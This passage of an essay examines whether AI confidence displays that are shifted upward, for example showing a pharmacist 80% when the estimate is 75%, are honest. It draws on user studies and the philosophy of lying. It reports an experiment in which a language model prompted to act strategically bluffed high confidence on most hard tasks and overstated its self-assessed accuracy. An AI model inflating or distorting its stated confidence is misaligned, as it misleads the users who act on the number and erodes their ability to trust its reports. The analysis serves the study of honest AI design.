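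The two sets of results probably differ because the AI's advantage over people was much larger in one task than in the other. In Li and colleagues' task, people were right about 65% of the time without help, and the AI was right 70% of the time, so copying it every time would have gained them only about 5 points. Participants who saw calibrated numbers gained 11.9 points, reaching about 77%, which they could have done only by choosing when to follow the AI. The shifted numbers seem to have made them worse at choosing. In the painting task, copying every answer would have gained people 26 points, so almost anything that made them copy more helped. Adding points to the confidence number a pharmacist sees will probably help her if the system is far better than she is at judging drug questions, and harm her if the two are about equally good. The confidence record can't be used to tell which is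 the case, because it covers only the system's answers.

The table compares these adjustments with the one in the running example. The last column gives the number of checked answers that would refute each, calculated with the formula.

| Adjustment | Points added | Checked answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist's 75% shown as 80% | 5 | about 300 |
| Li and colleagues' 70% shown as 80% | 10 | about 85 |
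| 75% raised by Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula with $\alpha=\beta=1$ | 14 | about 40 |

### Newer evidence and what users learn

Later work mostly supports Li and colleagues. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to accept advice given with high confidence, even when it was wrong, and that low, miscalibrated confidence led them to reject accurate advice. Participants also rated the system as more useful when its confidence was high, which gives companies a commercial reason to raise the numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues report a more puzzling finding by Cao and co-workers, that confidence numbers helped people whether or not the numbers were calibrated.

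All these findings depend on what users believe about the numbers, and those beliefs can change. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence in a judgement about coloured dots, asked whether the AI was right, and immediately told them the answer. The AI was right exactly half the time. When its confidence was shifted too high or too low, people learned to compensate within 50 rounds.

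| Display | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher numbers on wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident display added 1 to the log odds of the standard numbers, the same shift as $\beta=1$ in Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula, and by the end it no longer affected accuracy. Only the reversed numbers remained hard for many people, and 44% of those shown them never learned to use them. Learning was unusually easy in this task because the confidence numbers separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and people got feedback immediately. A pharmacist may wait weeks to find out whether an answer was right, or never find out, so she would learn much more slowly.

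If pharmacists do learn, the designers must increase their adjustment to preserve its benefit. A confidence of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1, so showing 80% in place of 75% multiplies the odds by 4/3. Once pharmacists mentally undo that increase, the designers have to display 84% for it to feel like 80%. That is the highest rate in any recorded group that contains the pharmacist's answer, and after the next round of learning the designers would have to exceed it by displaying 88%.

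## Can a defensible number still be dishonest?

The evidence may be consistent with the 80% on the pharmacist's screen, but honesty also depends on what the speaker believes. In *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili summarizes the usual definition of a lie as an explicit assertion of something the speaker believes to be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition also requires the speaker to address another person and intend that person to believe the statement.

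Neither version requires the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner thinks his comrade is with cousins, but he tells the guards to look in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Some philosophers hold that a lie must also be false. Even if the argument from ambiguity succeeded, it would clear the designers of lying only on that definition.

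The argument offers some protection to a designer who sincerely believes that "80%" is neither true nor false. He doesn't believe it is false, so on the traditional definition he can't be lying. But by the same reasoning, a childless beggar who says that all his children need medical attention isn't lying if he thinks the sentence has no truth value, even though he is trying to deceive people.

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that the deceiver takes to be false. A true statement can do this, and philosophers call such a statement a palter. Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night.

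If the company's logs show that the system's best estimate for an answer is 75%, but the company adjusts the display to 80%, users can come to believe that the best estimate is 80%. That belief is false whichever reference class the answer belongs in.

### A designer whose best estimate is 75%

Suppose Omar, a designer, has a best estimate of 75% that an AI's answer is correct, but displays 80% because pharmacists reject too many correct answers. If the display states the system's calibrated estimate, Omar is certain that the statement is false. If it expresses confidence in the answer, whether it is dishonest depends on how far the displayed number can differ from his best estimate before the difference counts as dishonest.

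In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili calls an assertion insincere when the speaker's degree of belief differs significantly from the degree their words express. *Gradual Lies* (2026) similarly proposes that the degree of lying is the degree of assertion minus the degree of belief. If a displayed percentage measures the strength of an assertion, the gap is 5 points for Omar's 80% and would be 24 for 99%.

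Marsili gives the example of a politician who is 75% confident that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. He overstates his confidence by 25 points if he says "certainly" and understates it by the same amount if he says "perhaps", which Marsili puts at 50%. People tend to judge the overstatement more harshly, because it commits the speaker more strongly and understatement looks like caution. But Marsili doesn't count every overstatement as a lie. If the politician says flatly that Iraq has the weapons, he may mislead people, but he believes the claim is probably true.

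Omar's 5 points look minor by that standard, but 80% is more exact than "certainly", and a pharmacist may compare it with an exact cutoff. If she acts only above 78%, the 5 points decide what she does, which is a good reason to call the gap significant. A number that is too low also does harm, because it leads her to reject good advice.

Omar's best defence is about his intentions. Suppose pharmacists take five points off every number they see. He displays 80% so that the pharmacist will end up at 75%, the figure he believes. Philosophers have discussed a similar case, the "altruistic lie", in which a speaker tells a distrustful listener something untrue so that the listener will reach a true belief. On the traditional definition this isn't a lie, because the speaker doesn't want the listener to believe the words. In 2017 the philosopher Sam Krauss proposed a definition that requires the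 lie to leave the listener worse off, instead of requiring the speaker to disbelieve it. Omar's display may not be a lie on that definition either. If answers like this one are right 75% of the time, a pharmacist who believes 75% has a better expected Brier score (0.1875) than one who believes 70% (0.19), as the pharmacist would if Omar displayed 75%.

The defence has two weaknesses. First, Omar's plan requires the pharmacist to think that the system's estimate is 80%, since she subtracts five points from that figure. Under one variant of the traditional definition of lying, based on work by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a speaker lies if he disbelieves his statement and wants the listener to think he believes it. Omar's display fits that variant if it counts as a statement by the designers. Second, he shows the number to many people, and anyone who takes it at face value ends up five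 points too high.

### A designer whose belief is a range

Another designer, Peter, has weighed the same record and believes only that the probability is somewhere from 60% to 84%. The screen has room for one number, and any number he displays will be more precise than his belief, so that extra precision can't make him dishonest. The table shows how far each choice could be from his belief, in percentage points.

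| Number shown | Largest overstatement | Largest understatement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 24 |
| 72% | 12 | 12 |
| 80% | 20 | 4 |
| 84% | 24 | 0 |

If lying is defined by a gap between what someone believes and what they say, it is unclear whether 80% is a lie, because Peter has no single degree of belief to compare it with. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds the stricter view that people lie when they assert something without qualification while being agnostic about whether it is true. On her view, even 72% would be a lie if the screen presents it as Peter's exact estimate. Marsili thinks definitions this broad wrongly count some people as liars, such as a politician who says whatever is convenient without considering whether it is true. By Shiffrin's standard, Peter could at least easily avoid lying by adding a qualification.

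Peter's reason for choosing a number matters more than the number. He could display 72% because it minimizes the largest possible error, or 60% because he never wants to overstate. Or he could display 80% because he has noticed that pharmacists act on 80% and hesitate at 72%. All three numbers are inside his range, but the last choice reflects what he wants the pharmacist to do, and she will take it as information about the drugs.

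### Would the number move if users changed?

We can tell these reasons apart by asking whether the displayed number would change if users' habits changed but the evidence, the groups and the stakes stayed the same. If it would, the designers chose it partly for its effect on users.

Omar's number depends on how pharmacists read it. If they take five points off, he displays 80%. If they start taking numbers at face value, he displays 75%, and if they start adding ten points, he displays 65%, even though the record is the same in all three cases. Peter's 72% doesn't change with how pharmacists read it, and neither does the 84% that another designer gets by sorting answers by user.

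Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their curve to simulated users, so fitting it to people who react differently would produce a different curve for the same advice. They acknowledge the ethical problem that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they present the work as a reason to study how people use advice.

A display can take account of the user and still pass the test. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calibrate numbers separately for each level of the user's own confidence. If the pharmacist became a better judge of answers, her numbers would change, but so would the success rates at those levels, so the evidence would have changed too. Writing "3 in 4" for people who misread percentages also passes, because the probability stays the same.

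Omar could object that speakers always adapt their words to their audience, so if pharmacists hear 80% as 75%, displaying 80% is how one tells them 75%. This works when both sides know the code, but the pharmacists don't know Omar's. A servant who tells a visitor that "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if both understand it as a polite way of saying that she doesn't want company. If the pharmacists learned Omar's code, they would convert 80% back to 75% and then, unless their habit had changed, take off their usual five points.

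Outsiders can't read a designer's motives, so they need something else to check. An auditor could rerun software like that of Vodrahalli and colleagues on users with different habits and compare the numbers. With a human team, an auditor could ask whether the designers settled on their method before they saw how users reacted, and whether they used data on those reactions to set the number.

### Doesn't every number serve a purpose?

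The designers can reply that people always have a reason for choosing a group or a method. On Höltgen's account, people's purposes help select the probability, as when a company sorts answers by user because it cares how its pharmacists fare. If purposes are allowed to shape the number there, it seems arbitrary to object when Omar's purpose adds five points.

The reply is right that a company may choose its question, such as how often the system is right for pharmacists, but the record then determines the answer. The rate is 84% because 252 of 300 answers were right, and it would have been 60% if only 180 had been, however much the company wanted pharmacists to accept more advice. Omar's extra points come from his wish to change behaviour, so the reply fails there because his purpose determines the answer as well as the question.

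A company can also cheat in its choice of question. Suppose it sees rates of 60%, 75% and 84%, and sorts by user because it wants pharmacists to be less sceptical. The 84% it displays is a real rate from a large group, but if pharmacists had been too trusting, the company would have sorted by subject and displayed 60%. A company that sorts by user to predict its pharmacists' results would display 84% in both situations, so it passes the test that the first company fails.

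Stakes are harder to classify. Peter might display 60% because a wrong answer about a drug could injure a patient. That reason doesn't depend on anybody's habits, so it passes. But the pharmacist will read the 60% as a probability, when it also includes a judgement about harm. If she then makes her own allowance for harm, it will be counted twice. Peter could instead display 72% and add a warning to check the answer.

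### The pull towards the upper end

Omar and Peter mean well, but a company that earns more when people follow its system's advice has a reason to prefer high numbers even when they don't help the user. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this incentive with a mathematical model and an experiment on a language model.

In their game, a user has a task worth 1 unit to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay an AI agent a fee of 0.10 to try. Delegating a task with success probability $p$ is worth $p-0.10$ to her, against $0.50$ for doing it herself, so she should delegate when $p$ is above 60%. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy, giving it an 85% chance of success, or hard, giving it a 15% chance, and then reports either 85% or 15%. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one reports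 whatever earns the most fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know which type she faces, or how often the agent gets easy tasks. She sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegates.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of this game, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Suppose that even strategic agents reported honestly and the user knew it. She would then take a report of 85% to mean an easy task. If the agent failed, she would put it down to the 15% chance of bad luck and think no worse of its honesty. Because she trusts the report, an agent with a hard task could claim 85%, collect the fee and lose nothing when it failed. The high report would even make it look more able, because able agents get more easy tasks.

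When every strategic agent claims 85% on every task, the report is worth much less. Suppose the user thinks that half of all agents are strategic and that half of all tasks are easy. Out of 100 tasks, she hears 85% on all 50 easy ones and on 25 hard ones, so the real chance of success after that report is

$$\frac{50}{75}\times0.85+\frac{25}{75}\times0.15\approx 62\%.$$

She still delegates, because 62% is just above her cutoff. She expects to gain 0.52 units, barely more than from doing the task herself. If she had been given an honest 85%, she would have expected 0.75.

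Reputation can hold the agent back if one failure would lose it the user's trust. Let $\delta$ be the weight that the agent puts on the present fee and $1-\delta$ the weight on the next one. Bluffing on a hard task gains the present fee and has an 85% chance of losing the next, so it pays when

$$\delta>0.85\,(1-\delta),$$

that is, when $\delta$ is above about 46%. Below that, the agent bluffs only some of the time. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task however patient it is.

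Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told it the true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentives rather than a poor estimate. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, and about 4,000 responses, the model claimed 85% on 56% of the hard tasks. On easy tasks it reported the truth 98% of the time. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. The four other prompt wordings they report produced higher bluffing rates, from 62% to 86%.

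In another test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its own chances of being right. It was overconfident by 9.6 points on average when asked directly and by 19.2 in the game. The gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9 in the game. When it claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

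These results show that a model can distort its confidence when it is given a reason to, but not how often chatbots do so in ordinary use. The researchers told the model in its prompt that it was "strategic", that its signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. They tested only one model and simulated the user with equations. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human approval could create a similar incentive without anyone intending it, but their experiment didn't test that.

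The game also gives the agent one true probability, and the bluff from 15% to 85% is far outside any defensible range. The claim that incentives also affect which number a company picks within such a range is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one. Suppose the evidence rules out no number from 60% to 84%, and a company earns a fee whenever a pharmacist acts, which she does above 75%. Any number from 76% to 84% then earns the fee, and any lower number earns nothing. In the game, a failure is nearly six times as likely after a bluff as after an honest 85%, so failures are informative. If the company displays 80% on answers that are right 75% of the time, failures are only 1.25 times as likely as the display implies. Even if the real rate is 60%, they are only twice as likely. One failure would hardly damage the company's reputation, and in the game a strategic agent always bluffs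 under that condition. A company that had to pay for wrong answers would also have an incentive to display a lower number.

### Naming the group, the method or the range

Designers could remove much of the ambiguity with a few words beside the number. If the label reads "84% of past answers to pharmacists were right", an auditor can check it against the record, and the pharmacist can see what the figure leaves out. Angelina Jolie's 87% risk presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and Höltgen notes that different doctors might use different categories. A patient who knows the category can ask whether anything else about her affects her risk.

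A company can name the group its number covers and still palter, or mislead with a true statement. It could truthfully report the 84% rate for pharmacists and leave out the 60% rate for rare drugs, much as Mary misled by truthfully reporting Valentino's illness. Showing both rates would avoid this.

Naming the method matters most for Omar. His label would be something like "Our estimate is 75%, but we show 80% because pharmacists reject too many correct answers." This gives the pharmacist no false belief about the estimate, but it probably also ends the adjustment's effect, since she can now use the 75%. If an adjustment works only while users don't know about it, it works by deceiving them. Omar could instead show 75% and recommend in plain words that she act on the answer.

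Disclosing a rule helps users only if they can reverse it. Users who know that the designers add five points to every number can subtract five, but if the designers display 80% for everything between 60% and 84%, knowing that doesn't let users recover the original. Arghal and colleagues found the same problem with their model's reports. They calculated that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the model reports would let her recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the rest of the information.

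A range suits Peter because he believes "60% to 84%" and no longer has to choose a single number. He could still pick the groups that set the ends of the range based on the effect he wants, so the test of changed habits applies to ranges too.

Experiments are needed to find out whether users would understand such labels, because the work on shifted numbers gives only indirect evidence. When Li and colleagues warned people about bad confidence numbers, many distrusted the AI's answers too. Users can also be too suspicious. Arghal and colleagues calculate that if every agent is strategic but more than 73% of them are able, a user who believes every report does better than one who allows for bluffing but misjudges the mix of agents. A pharmacist seldom gets the immediate feedback that let Li and Steyvers's participants correct for a steady shift, so a label would have to give her the size of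 the adjustment as well as its direction. Experimenters would need to ask her what she thinks the number means and record whether she acts on it, because she could read the label correctly and still take off five points out of habit.
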